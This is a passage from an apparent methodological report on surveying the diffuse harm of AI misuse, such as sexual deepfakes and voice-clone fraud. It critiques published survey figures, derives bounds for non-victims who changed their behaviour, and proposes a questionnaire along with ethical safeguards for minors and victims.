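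Assessors need to record dates as well as whether each person is a victim. If a woman stopped posting in January and someone made a fake image of her in June, she is a victim when interviewed but was not one when she stopped. Her loss from January to June belongs in the total for diffuse harm. The interviewer should therefore ask victims when they first learned of the misuse and compare that date with when their behavior changed.

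The classes should also be specific to the misuse under assessment. Someone who has received insulting messages is a victim of abuse but not of AI misuse. An assessor should record other abuse separately, because it may have caused a respondent's self-censorship.

### Victims who do not know

Some victims will answer "no" because they don't know they were targeted. Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, reports on the audit of European parliamentarians, in which researchers could find a targeted politician's name even if the politician didn't know about the deepfakes. A survey of the same people would count only those who knew.

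Some victims of impersonation do not know they are victims. A man may never learn that a fraudster used his voice to call strangers. A person who fully believes a fake has no reason to report it, so a survey can count only deceptions that failed or that the target later discovered.

Some people may not know that fake images of them exist. This makes surveys unreliable for counting victims, but it has little effect on a measure of diffuse harm. If a woman doesn't know about a fake image of her, the image can't be why she stopped posting. She may have stopped for the same reasons as non-victims, so an assessor can safely count her as a non-victim.

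People who only suspect that they are victims are harder to classify. Victims of drink-spiking often can't confirm it, so LeSuBiA asked about suspicion, and 5.2 per cent of people suspected that someone had spiked their drink at least once in their lives. A survey on AI misuse could follow this model by offering the answers "yes", "I suspect so", "no" and "don't know". It could then give the results twice, once counting suspected cases as victims and once as non-victims.

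Other victims know what happened but won't say so, particularly if a partner is listening. LeSuBiA's interviewers learned to interview people in private, and the researchers discarded cases in which a partner had influenced the answers. Victims who stay silent will be counted as non-victims, which may make diffuse harm look larger than it is.

### Two surveys that produced headlines

On 28 September 2026 the Deutscher Frauenrat, the umbrella organisation of German women's associations, published a survey titled *Digitale Gewalt lässt Frauen online verstummen* ("digital violence silences women online"). Five months earlier, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) had reported on a survey of women in public life around the world in *Tipping point*, written for UN Women. Both surveys found widespread self-censorship, but their results answer different questions.

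| | Deutscher Frauenrat | Posetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,380 women aged 18 to 74 in Germany | 641 women in public life in 119 countries |
| Recruitment | A sample described as representative | Partner networks, with participants passing the survey on |
| Headline result | Two thirds change their online behaviour | 41% self-censor on social media |
| Stated reason | Worry about digital violence | Online violence that the respondent experiences |
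| Separate figure for non-victims | None announced | None |

The Frauenrat's result is meant to apply to all women in Germany between 18 and 74, so it leaves out girls under 18. If the sample was random, its size would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Calling a sample "representative" doesn't mean it was random, as the Marketagent survey shows. If the women came from an online panel, those who have largely left the internet are missing, and the result could be too low.

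The announcement combines the behaviour and the reason for it in one finding, that women change what they do "out of worry about digital violence". If the interviewers also combined them in one question, that question was leading and the figure could be much too high. The figure also covers different kinds of change. Sittenauer (2026), in *Digitale sexualisierte Gewalt*, gives the exact figure, 67 per cent, for sharing fewer pictures and less personal information, while the Frauenrat also mentions giving up online activities and withdrawing from digital spaces. A woman who keeps her address off the internet may lose nothing by it, so the 67 per cent can't be used to measure harm.

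The two-thirds figure also covers worries that don't involve AI. ntv's *Frauenrat* (2026) lists threats and unwanted messages alongside sexualised deepfakes as women's worries. A woman who shares less because strangers send her crude messages would be counted even if nudifier apps did not exist.

ntv also reported that the abuse has consequences even when women only hear about cases from others. This is the most important claim for anyone studying diffuse harm, and the Frauenrat makes a similar one, that women who are not directly affected also restrict themselves. A separate percentage for these women would show how large the effect is. The announcement gives only shares of victims by type of abuse. One in five women aged 18 to 39 had encountered sexualised deepfakes of themselves (a very high figure compared with other estimates), and more than one woman in eight had received threats of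 sexualised violence online.

The UN Women survey's methods are explained more clearly. Between August and November 2025, UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists distributed the survey in five languages through organisations they trusted, partly to keep out fake responses. They also invited people who had answered a similar survey in 2020 and agreed to take part in later research. Posetti and colleagues received 1,588 valid responses and analysed the 874 that covered all the key questions, including 641 from women.

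They write that the results are "not generalizable", although they think many of the patterns may apply more widely. The survey averaged about five women per country, which is too few to describe any one country, but it is good evidence that women in public life censor themselves in many places. The 41 per cent figure describes only the women who answered, a caution Lacroix omits when she repeats it in a summary for City St George's, University of London.

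The networks reached at least one person who had withdrawn, a journalist and community organiser who described resigning in December 2023 because she could no longer cope with the pressure. Nobody can tell how many others like her the survey missed.

The researchers asked women how they had reacted to the online violence they had experienced, and the women selected all the replies that applied, including "I self-censor on social media". A woman who has never been attacked but stays quiet to avoid it has no experience to react to. She might leave that reply blank, or select it anyway because it describes what she does. The 41 per cent is therefore a poor measure of self-censorship among non-victims, and could be too low for the whole group.

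Six per cent of the victims in this survey had been the target of deepfakes or manipulated images, and about a quarter had experienced some kind of AI-assisted abuse. At least some of the women who censored themselves must therefore have been reacting to other things.

Self-censorship on social media was 45 per cent among journalists, 43 per cent among human rights defenders and activists, and 50 per cent among writers and other public communicators. Every group is above the overall 41 per cent, which can happen because women could choose more than one profession. A woman who is both a journalist and an activist counts once in the total and twice in the breakdown, and women with several roles may censor themselves more.

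Posetti and colleagues also compare journalists over time. In 2020, 30 per cent of 714 women journalists censored themselves on social media, compared with 45 per cent of 351 in 2025. A statistical test showed that chance alone would almost never produce such a gap, but the test assumes that both groups are random samples from the same kind of population. The networks decided who received the survey, and women with worse experiences may have been more willing to answer the second time. Because both surveys used similar methods, comparing them is more informative than looking at either percentage alone. The rise of 15 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't measure how much more women journalists in general now censor themselves.

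### Calculating bounds for non-victims

Even without a separate figure for non-victims, we can calculate the range it must fall in. Take 1,000 women, of whom 670 changed their behaviour, and suppose that 200 are victims. If all 200 victims changed their behaviour, so did 470 of the 800 non-victims, or 59 per cent. If no victims did, all 670 women who changed their behaviour were non-victims, or 84 per cent of the 800.

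In general, let *s* be the share of everyone who changed their behaviour and *v* the share who are victims. Let *y* be the share of victims who changed and *x* the share of non-victims who changed. Then:

*s* = *v* × *y* + (1 − *v*) × *x*

and therefore:

*x* = (*s* − *v* × *y*) / (1 − *v*)

Only *y* is unknown on the right-hand side, and it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lower bound, (*s* − *v*) / (1 − *v*), and setting it to 0 gives the upper bound, *s* / (1 − *v*). If the lower result is negative, the bound is 0, and if the upper result is above 1, the bound is 1.

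The Frauenrat's announcement doesn't give a combined share of victims, so *v* has to come from another source or from one of the announcement's shares for a single type of abuse. LeSuBiA found that 20.0 per cent of women had experienced digital violence within five years in the broad sense, which includes digital forms of stalking, sexual harassment and psychological abuse by a partner. It also found that 9.2 per cent had experienced digital violence in their lifetimes in the narrow sense, which covers only acts that require digital tools. In Bitkom (2026), 25 per cent of 1,004 people aged 16 and over, including men, said they had been affected by digital violence. The Frauenrat says that just under a third of women have experienced the spreading of intimate images without consent, which the table takes as 32 per cent of all respondents. It isn't clear whether that share refers to all women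 or only to those aged 18 to 39.

| Source of *v* | *v* | Non-victims who changed their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber, narrow sense, lifetime | 9.2% | 64–74% |
| Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber, broad sense, five years | 20.0% | 59–84% |
| Bitkom, all adults and older teenagers | 25% | 56–89% |
| Deutscher Frauenrat, intimate images only | 32% | 51–99% |

The broad LeSuBiA figure is the best match, because the Frauenrat also asked about more than deepfakes. The match is imperfect because LeSuBiA covers women aged 16 to 85 and its interviews ended in January 2025. But the lower bound is above one half in every row, so if the 67 per cent figure is sound, most women who were not victims have changed their behaviour, and the Frauenrat is right that the effect extends beyond victims.

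The range narrows to 59 to 67 per cent if we also assume that victims are at least as likely as non-victims to change their behaviour, because the share among non-victims then can't be higher than the share among everyone. The assumption seems reasonable but isn't certain. Women who post a lot may be more likely both to become victims and to keep posting as before, and in Rosenbaum and Baumer's Chicago survey, victims of robbery and assault scored no higher on avoidance than other people.

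Shares for separate types of abuse can't simply be added to obtain *v*, because one woman may have experienced several. Among women aged 18 to 39, 20 per cent had encountered deepfakes of themselves. If the 32 per cent for intimate images refers to the same age group, the share with either experience is between 32 per cent, if the larger group includes all of the smaller one, and 52 per cent, if the groups don't overlap. More than three quarters of young women restrict what they do online. With *s* at 75 per cent, the share of non-victims who do so is at least 63 per cent if *v* is 32 per cent, and at least 48 per cent if *v* is 52 per cent. The upper bound is 100 per cent in both cases, because the formula gives a figure above 100.

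The bounds account only for uncertainty about which women changed their behaviour. They don't correct for a biased sample or a leading question, and an error in *s* can change the conclusion. If a two-step question had found that only 15 per cent of women changed their behaviour because of digital violence, then with *v* at 20 per cent the range would be 0 to 19 per cent, and victims could explain the whole effect.

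Anyone with the individual answers can count the non-victims who changed their behaviour, so they don't need bounds. An assessor who commissions a survey should ask for this table in the contract, with the number of respondents in each of the four classes. An assessor judging someone else's survey should request the table from the sponsor before relying on a range that may be 25 points wide.

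## Applying the method to synthetic sexual imagery

People who fear robbery can avoid dark streets, and they know if they have been robbed. Synthetic sexual imagery is different because its maker needs only an ordinary photograph, can work from anywhere at any hour, and may never tell the person in the picture. An assessor who replaces "burglary" with "deepfakes" in a street-crime questionnaire will ask about precautions that make little sense here and miss some that people take.

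### What has to change in the questions

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) covers 24,105 AI-made sexual images and related posts from a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and concludes that people who aren't celebrities are now the main targets. Because an ordinary photograph is enough to make such an image, people can't protect themselves just by posting less. A woman with no account may still appear on websites run by her employer, her running club or her sister. Questions about behaviour should therefore cover pictures that other people take and post. Otherwise they would miss changes such as skipping a team photo or asking a friend to delete a picture.

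People can check whether their home has been broken into, but they have no similar way to confirm that no fake nude of them exists. The victimisation question should therefore begin "As far as you know" and accept "I suspect so" as an answer. Some people may also search for their own name or face every few weeks. This takes time and may keep the worry going, so any longer survey should ask about it.

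Staying at home doesn't protect people from being depicted in synthetic sexual imagery, and closing an account doesn't remove pictures that others have saved. Some frightened people will keep behaving as before because they see no change that would protect them. A low figure for avoidance would not show that they are unworried, so a survey needs separate questions about worry.

The danger may also come from someone close. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes a survey in which people who admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images had most often targeted current or former partners. A woman might respond by no longer sending pictures to her boyfriend but leave her public profile unchanged, so interviewers should ask about private pictures as well as public ones.

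### What people are afraid of

Interviews are the best way to find out what people think would happen to them. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45 in Bengali, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The women were most frightened by how quickly people would accept a fake as proof and judge them by it. One said sex was so taboo that she wouldn't know how to begin explaining a fake to her parents. Another expected people to forgive a boy but call a girl "bad".

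Other students circulated sexual images with the face of a 23-year-old student, whom the researchers call Riya. She was pressured to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. She didn't go to the police because she expected them to fail and the publicity to make things worse. Several other women also thought staying silent was safer than reporting.

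Many of the women restricted who could see their pictures or avoided posting recognisable ones, though one said her photographs still appeared in Google searches after she had locked her profile. Another, who travels a lot, knew about deepfakes but kept posting because she loved it and thought of her accounts as a diary, so a survey about avoidance would record no effect on her.

Interviews with fifteen women, recruited partly through acquaintances, can't show how common any of this is in Bangladesh. Some of the women had experienced abuse themselves, so not all of their fear counts as diffuse harm. But the interviews are useful for writing survey answer options, since a researcher in London or Berlin might not think to list "my parents would make me leave university".

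Girls in Britain have described a similar fear. DIGIT reports that girls surveyed by the online-safety group Internet Matters said they would feel ashamed and feared that a teacher or parent might think the images were real.

A fake can also put someone in danger when few people believe it. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) recalls the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whom attackers targeted with a fake pornographic video in 2018. Few people thought it was real, but she still received rape threats. A question such as "How worried are you that people would believe a fake?" would miss a woman who expects threats from men who know the image is fake. It is better to ask what would worry her most about such an image and let her answer in her own words.

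### How many people are afraid

The results of four British surveys from 2024 and 2025 differ widely. The most fully documented, *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,403 adults from the online panel Prolific, matched to the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity. The security company ESET (2024) published a survey of more than 2,000 people in the same year. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,700 people for the police's chief scientific adviser, and IT Security Guru (2025) reported on a survey of 1,000 adults by the company VerifyLabs.AI.

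| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sippy and colleagues | "Somewhat" or "very" fearful of becoming a target of deepfake pornography | 26% |
| VerifyLabs.AI, in IT Security Guru | Deepfake nudes or videos of themselves or their child are what they fear most about deepfakes | 35% |
| ESET | Worried about becoming a victim of deepfake pornography | 50% |
| Desroches and colleagues | "Somewhat" or "very" worried about having a deepfake made of them | About 60% |

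The first and third rows describe nearly the same event in the same country and year, yet one figure is almost double the other. ESET asked about worry, which people admit to more readily than fear, and it used a different sample. The published results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. The highest figure covers deepfakes of any kind, including ones that make someone appear to say something offensive.

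The VerifyLabs.AI figure is the hardest to use because it is based on which kind of deepfake people fear most. It can include someone who is barely concerned about deepfakes and exclude someone who is terrified of fake nudes but fears fraud even more. It also combines fear for oneself with fear for one's child. A father's worry about his daughter is real, but his worry and hers need separate questions.

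None of the four figures shows how often anyone worried.

Sippy and colleagues also found that more people feared a deepfake being used to trick their friends or family out of money (61 per cent) than feared deepfake pornography. The researchers write that women were 127 per cent more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography. That figure comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds, so it does not mean that women were more than twice as likely to have this fear. Working back from the overall 26 per cent gives roughly 34 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men, which makes women a little less than twice as likely. The difference may arise partly because men are less willing to admit fear and partly because women expect worse consequences.

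### Surveys of young people

Incident counts cover a few of the schoolchildren whom adult surveys leave out. The IWF, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, can count only the children who contact it. Its *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* is about young people who reported nude or sexual images of themselves and said the images were fake or manipulated.

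In the best recent survey, *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) questioned people aged 16 to 18 in Australia in early 2026. In a publication with the same title, ICMEC Australia, the child-protection organisation that supported the work, describes the 1,894 respondents as nationally representative. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had.

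The words "or had a close friend who had" make a large difference. If one pupil in a group of 100 is a victim and has three close friends in the group, four pupils would answer yes. That is one in 25, although only one in 100 is a victim. Kelly (2026), in *Sword and shield*, writes that one in 25 young Australians "has experienced this kind of abuse", leaving out the friends, even though Kelly works for ICMEC Australia. The combined figure also has a drawback for assessing diffuse harm, because it groups victims with the non-victims closest to them.

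The Australian survey covers victimisation and whom young people told, so an assessor who wants to know what teenagers have given up needs to add questions about behaviour. Parents can report what they themselves have given up, but a mother who has stopped posting pictures of her son may not know that he now avoids cameras at football. Teachers can help check dates, since they will remember when pupils began refusing to appear in the class photo, but they can't say why every pupil refused.

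### Why estimates of victimisation disagree

In November 2026, researchers led by Nicola Henry at RMIT University in Melbourne published a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Seven per cent had experienced AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The term covered using AI to make or alter an intimate image of someone, sharing such an image, and threatening to release one. About 87 per cent of the victims said the abuse had affected their health, relationships, work or finances.

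Other researchers have published figures from 2 to 38 per cent. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) report the lowest in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, and Döring and Le (2026) include it in an overview. Flynn and McCook give the highest. The 14.1 per cent figure comes from a 2019 survey that Sippy and colleagues summarise.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
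| Umbach and colleagues | People in ten countries | A synthetic intimate image of the respondent | 2.2% |
| RMIT | Over 7,200 adults in three countries | An AI-generated intimate image made, shared or threatened | 7% (women 3.8%, men 10.2%) |
| 2019 survey | 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand | The same acts, with deepfakes or other digitally altered images | 14.1% |
| Deutscher Frauenrat | Women aged 18 to 39 in Germany | Encountering sexualised deepfakes of oneself | 20% |
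| Flynn and McCook | 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand | Any image-based sexual abuse since the age of 16 | 37.7% |

The two samples of 6,109 are almost certainly the same people, so the difference between 14.1 and 37.7 per cent comes from how each figure defines abuse. The larger figure includes real photographs taken or shared without consent. The smaller one includes photos edited without AI, so it would be wrong to conclude that abuse halved between 2019 and the RMIT survey.

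Consent can also complicate a definition. One of the Bangladeshi women and her boyfriend had used an app to make playful kissing videos, and after they broke up he sent the videos to her husband. Her case would count under a question about images shared without consent, but not under one about images made without consent.

In the RMIT survey, men reported abuse at more than twice women's rate, which is surprising because searches of deepfake sites find mostly women. In the audit of European parliamentarians, for example, women were far more likely to appear than men. Threats may explain some of this discrepancy, since Zheng reports in *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* that men experience more of them. According to Hedrih, people in the same three-country survey who admitted to sharing fakes also said more often that the images showed men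 (56 per cent) than women (41 per cent). Surveys also count only people who know they are victims, which includes men being blackmailed but may exclude women whose pictures strangers trade on forums.

Women in the survey reported more negative effects than men, including fear for their safety, so the higher rate among men doesn't mean that men suffer more harm overall.

A few careless answers can also distort the results when an experience is rare. Sippy and colleagues showed people invented headlines about political deepfakes, and on average 3.5 per cent said they had come across them. People are less likely to be mistaken about a nude image of themselves, but some click through paid questionnaires without reading. If 2 per cent of people are victims and 2 per cent of the rest tick "yes" by mistake, the measured rate will be about 4 per cent, and about half of the apparent victims will be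 errors. This is a known risk with commercial survey panels, and the RMIT respondents came from those of Sago, a market research company. An assessor can ask whether people have heard of an invented app, then repeat the analysis without those who say they have.

The estimates for women that differ most are RMIT's 3.8 per cent and the Frauenrat's one in five. Age explains part of the gap, because the RMIT figure covers women of all ages and younger people reported more abuse. Even if two fifths of the women in the RMIT sample were under 40 and every victim was among them, the rate for women under 40 would be 9.5 per cent, less than half the Frauenrat's figure.

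The RMIT survey also left out anything that happened before the age of 18, so a woman of 19 could report only the past year or so. Country probably matters less, because Australia's rate (7.7 per cent) was close to the average for all three countries. Timing could matter more, since RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* dates the project to 2024, while the Frauenrat published in September 2026, after nudifier apps had spread further and Grok had generated undressed images of women on X.

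Wording is another likely cause. RMIT's definition names particular acts, but "encountering" deepfakes is vague, so some women may have counted deepfakes they had seen of other people. In the UK survey, 18.8 per cent of adults had come across deepfake pornography of anyone.

LeSuBiA, the German victimisation survey, gives another reason to doubt the one-in-five figure. Women aged 18 to 39 make up roughly three in ten German women between 16 and 85, so if a fifth of them had been victims, those victims would be about 6 per cent of all women in the wider age range. But LeSuBiA found that only 9.2 per cent of women had ever experienced digital violence in the narrow sense, which also covers fake profiles, abuse in online games and much else. Younger victims of deepfakes would have to account for about two thirds of those women. A rise since the interviews ended in January 2025 could explain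 this, but it would have to be very steep.

These differences affect estimates of diffuse harm. If 30 per cent of young women have cut back on posting and 3.8 per cent are victims, at least 27 per cent of non-victims must have cut back. If a fifth are victims, that minimum falls to 12.5 per cent. Assessors can avoid the problem by asking about victimisation and behaviour in the same survey.

### A questionnaire

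On 2 December 2026 Britain opened an eight-week consultation on the scale and impact of online image abuse (Ministry of Justice, *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026). The minister, Alex Davies-Jones, said nobody should have to live with the fear of it. The call is aimed at people with relevant experience and the organisations that support them, so it could produce good accounts of the abuse, but it can't show how many people who haven't been victims live with that fear. A population survey with ten items like these could estimate that number.

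| Item | Wording | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed activity | "Since 1 January 2026, have you shared pictures in which people could recognise you more often than in 2025, about as often, less often or not at all?" ("I didn't in 2025" is also an answer.) "When did the change begin?" | Everyone |
| 2. Reason, unprompted | "What led to the change?" "Anything else?" | Those who share less or have stopped |
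| 3. Loss | "Did you enjoy sharing them at the time?" "Do you miss it now?" | Those who share less or have stopped |
| 4. Awareness | "Some people use AI to make nude or sexual pictures of real people without their agreement. Had you heard of this before today?" | Everyone |
| 5. Filter | "In the past year, have you ever worried that somebody might do this to you?" | Those who had heard of it |
| 6. Frequency | "On how many days in the past four weeks did you worry about it?" (None, 1–3, 4–10, more than 10) | Those who said yes to item 5 |
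| 7. Last episode | "On the last occasion, how worried were you?" (Not very, a little, quite, very) | Those who said yes to item 5 |
| 8. Quality of life | "How much does worry about this lower your quality of life?" (I don't worry about it, not at all, a little, quite a lot, a great deal) | Those who had heard of it |
| 9. Reason, prompted | "Did the possibility of such pictures play any part in the change you described?" | Those who share less or have stopped and did not mention AI misuse in item 2 |
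| 10. Victimisation | "As far as you know, has anyone made such a picture, or shared or threatened to share one, of you or of someone you know personally?" (Me, I suspect me, someone I know, no, don't know, prefer not to say; choose all that apply.) "When did you first learn of it?" | Everyone |

The questions about behaviour come first because they don't mention AI, so people answer them before the interviewer has introduced the idea. The interviewer also asks item 9 of people who answered "no" to item 4. They can't have cut back because of something they had never heard of, so the share who say they did shows how often the item produces false answers.

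Item 4 describes the misuse because people may know the word "deepfake" without knowing much about deepfakes. More than four in five people in the UK survey had heard the word, but *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) found low familiarity with the technology among the same three-country respondents. People who said no to item 5 also answer item 8, because some of them may live with constant unease.

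The questionnaire leaves out perceived risk to save space. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Perceived risk of victimisation by AI-enabled crimes* (2026) measured it in a large national survey because people who overestimate the danger may avoid useful technology, while those who underestimate it may not protect themselves. An assessor planning an information campaign should add a question about perceived risk. Other groups may need a different first item. For local politicians, it could ask about invitations to stand for office that they considered and declined.

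### Scoring two respondents

Jana and Marta are both invented. Jana is the schoolgirl who deleted her beach pictures after another pupil made fake nudes of a classmate, and Marta is a 34-year-old estate agent.

| Item | Jana | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed activity | Not at all, since March | Less often, since February |
| 2. Reason, unprompted | "Someone made fake nudes of a girl in my class" | "I started a new job" |
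| 3. Loss | Enjoyed it and misses it | Enjoyed it but doesn't miss it |
| 4. Awareness | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Filter | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Frequency | None | More than 10 days |
| 7. Last episode | Quite worried | Very worried |
| 8. Quality of life | A little | A great deal |
| 9. Reason, prompted | Not asked | Yes |
| 10. Victimisation | Someone I know | Me, learned of it in June |

Jana is a non-victim who knows a victim. She misses what she gave up and named AI misuse as her reason without prompting, so her loss belongs in even the lowest estimate of diffuse harm. She worried during the year but not in the past four weeks, probably because the pictures are gone, and the worry lowers her quality of life "a little". An assessor should publish two versions of the results, and she would therefore count as distressed in only one of them.

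Marta's answers add less to diffuse harm, though they look much more alarming. Because she is a victim, her distress belongs in the victims' total, and item 8 can't show whether any of it began before June. Her change in posting began before June, when she was not yet a victim, so it may count toward diffuse harm. But she mentioned AI misuse only when the interviewer raised it, and she doesn't miss posting, so her loss belongs in the highest estimate but not the lowest.

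The assessor would have counted Marta's change as harm to a victim if they had ignored the dates. Ranking people by worry alone would have put Jana near the bottom.

### Asking minors and victims

People should know what a survey is about before they agree to take part, but mentioning fake nudes in the introduction would bias the answers to the first three items. The interviewer can therefore ask for consent twice. At the start, she says that the survey is about life online, that some later questions concern sexual abuse, and that anyone can skip a question or stop. Before item 4, she explains the subject and asks whether the person wants to continue. If the person declines, the answers to the first three items can still be used with that person's permission.

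Researchers who survey children usually need a parent's permission as well. A letter headed "Survey on deepfake abuse" could lead a father to ask his daughter whether anything has happened to her, the conversation some girls fear most. Researchers have to be honest about the subject in the letter, but they can explain that the school is inviting every pupil and that parents will not see the answers. Older teenagers can sometimes consent for themselves, depending on the country. Leaving younger pupils out is easier, but researchers then can't find out how deepfake abuse has harmed them.

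When pupils complete the questionnaire in a classroom, its length can reveal who is a victim. If answering "yes" leads to six more questions, classmates can see who is still typing after everyone else has finished. Everybody should get about the same number of questions, with harmless ones replacing those that don't apply. The wording shouldn't name real nudifier apps or explain how they work, because that could give pupils the idea of using them. Boys told Internet Matters that they had used such apps on classmates.

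No researcher should ask a respondent to upload, link to or describe an image. Sexual images of children are illegal to possess in many countries, even when they are fake, and the assessment doesn't require any images. The assessor can separate victims from non-victims using item 10 alone. Asking who made the image and what it showed would cause distress for no benefit here, though it might be worthwhile in a study of victims.

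A child may still reveal that abuse is going on. The researchers have to check what the law requires, decide in advance whether they will pass this on, and tell pupils what they will do before the survey starts. If the survey is anonymous, they can't follow up, so they should give every pupil details of where to get help, including those who reported nothing. A helpline number alone may not be enough. Kelly reports that young Australians facing sexual extortion or solicitation involving AI were more likely to tell a chatbot than a teacher, a counsellor, the police or a helpline. The information could include a service pupils can text, and a trained person should be available at the school that day.

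Victims also need protection when researchers publish. Sultana and colleagues gave their participants false names, but they also reported Riya's age, her city and the pressure on her to resign from several student organisations. People at her university might recognise her from these details. Changing or omitting them would have weakened the study very little. A victim who fears publicity should also be able to read her story and approve it before publication.

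## Applying the method to impersonation

A father may fear being tricked by a fraudster who copies his daughter's voice to ask for money. His daughter may fear having her voice copied. Either of them may also fear that he will hang up when she calls for help in a real emergency, because he thinks the call is fake. The question "How worried are you about deepfakes?" doesn't distinguish between these three fears, which lead people to give up different things.

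### Three separate fears

Someone afraid of being deceived by an impersonator may stop answering the phone, while someone afraid of being impersonated may delete her podcast. Deleting the podcast does nothing to protect her from someone posing as a bank employee. People may also keep quiet because they fear that genuine evidence won't be believed. For example, a journalist might not publish a real recording of a minister because she expects the minister to say it is AI-generated.

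The YouGov survey for eco, a German internet industry association, shows how much the first two can differ. In August 2026, 55 per cent of the 2,012 respondents thought it very or fairly likely that a deepfake or similar AI manipulation would deceive them within five years. Only 28 per cent thought it likely that someone would make damaging or abusive AI content about them. So at least 27 per cent expected to be deceived but did not expect to be the subject of such content. If YouGov had asked only whether people expected deepfakes to affect them in either way, between 55 and 83 per cent would have said yes, and the result would not have shown which danger they had in mind.

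Both questions measure perceived risk, not fear. The second question also covers sexual images. It may miss a cloned voice in a private call, because people might not think of the call as content "about" them. Neither question covers the fear of not being believed.

It is hard to say whether the 55 per cent are too pessimistic. According to Euro Security's *One in ten Germans is a victim of cybercrime*, a 2026 government survey found that one in ten had been a victim in the past year and just over a quarter at some point in their lives. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found a similar lifetime share of 24 per cent for online fraud across the EU. Next to these figures, 55 per cent in five years looks high, but crime surveys would not count people who believed a fake without losing anything.

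### Surveys of cloned voices and fraud

Much of the recent survey data comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Truecaller and Hiya, which screen calls, published *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* and *AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting*, respectively. The insurer AXA commissioned the Swiss survey that Croci, Heer and Hermann (2026) report in *Cybersorgenmonitor 2026*, and the card issuer Credit One Bank published *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, based on an April 2025 survey, has no such sponsor.

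| Survey | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truecaller, United States | 29.7% received a deepfake voice call | Incidents, as people perceived them |
| Hiya, six countries | 31% received one in the past 12 months, and 15% don't know | Incidents, as people perceived them |
| Croci and colleagues, Switzerland | 52% worry about fraud that uses a false identity and time pressure | Overall worry, with no mention of AI |
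| Pew Research Center, United States | 68% expect AI to make online scams more common | A belief about society |
| Credit One Bank, United States | About 84% changed a financial habit because of concern about AI scams | Behaviour and its cause combined |

None of these figures measures how many people fear AI impersonation. The Swiss figure comes closest, but a con artist can use a false identity and time pressure over an ordinary telephone, without AI. In the same survey, 87 per cent expected AI to make online fraud more frequent, but people can expect that without worrying about themselves.

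The two figures for deepfake calls are also doubtful because they leave out people who believed the cloned voice and may include people who mistook a strange call on a bad line for AI. The 15 per cent of Hiya's respondents who said they didn't know probably gave the most accurate answer.

An independent poll suggests that the real figures are lower. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) covers 1,133 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. Among people who encounter scam attempts, 21 per cent of those aged 60 or over and 6 per cent of those under 30 said the scams included someone posing as a friend or relative, with or without AI. Truecaller also counted fake celebrities and public figures, so the results needn't match. It is harder to explain why Truecaller reports that 24.8 per cent of Americans lost money, apparently within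 a year, when only 21 per cent in Pew's survey had *ever* lost money to an online scam or attack.

Incident counts can also include such claims. OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, based on an article about deepfake calls. A tally of the entries would count tens of millions of alleged calls as one incident.

### Unanswered calls

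In July 2020, 80 per cent of American adults said they didn't generally answer calls from unknown numbers, and 19 per cent said they did (Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*). In 2026, AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that 21 per cent still answered. Credit One Bank reports that over half of respondents have stopped answering such calls, but this doesn't show a large effect of AI fraud, because half the population can't have stopped since 2020 if only a fifth were still answering then.

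The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but they show no sign of a large rise in unanswered calls. Many people who now cite AI scams probably stopped answering years ago because of robocalls or telemarketing, so interviewers need to ask when the habit began.

Ignoring unknown numbers can still do harm, whatever started the habit. The privacy company Cloaked surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2026, and Information Security Buzz reports that two thirds had missed an important call because they ignored an unknown number. One in three had missed a call from a healthcare provider. Truecaller found that 82 per cent of people had ignored important calls or texts, which ConsumerAffairs' *Why Americans are letting calls go to voicemail* attributes to concern about scams.

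Neither figure measures what people lost. In 2020, 67 per cent of Americans let unknown callers go to voicemail and then checked for a message. A patient who returns a hospital's message later that day has lost very little. The 14 per cent who also ignored voicemail are more likely to miss something that matters. During the pandemic, they were also less willing to deal with the health officials who phoned people exposed to COVID-19. A useful survey would record what happened after the missed call, such as a lost appointment or job opportunity.

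### Online banking and shopping

The best research on people who avoid online services is older than today's voice-cloning tools. *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance* (Riek, Böhme and Moore, 2015) uses a European Commission survey from March 2012. Interviewers visited 26,593 people in the 27 countries then in the EU, and the analysis covers the 17,773 who used the internet and answered enough of the questions.

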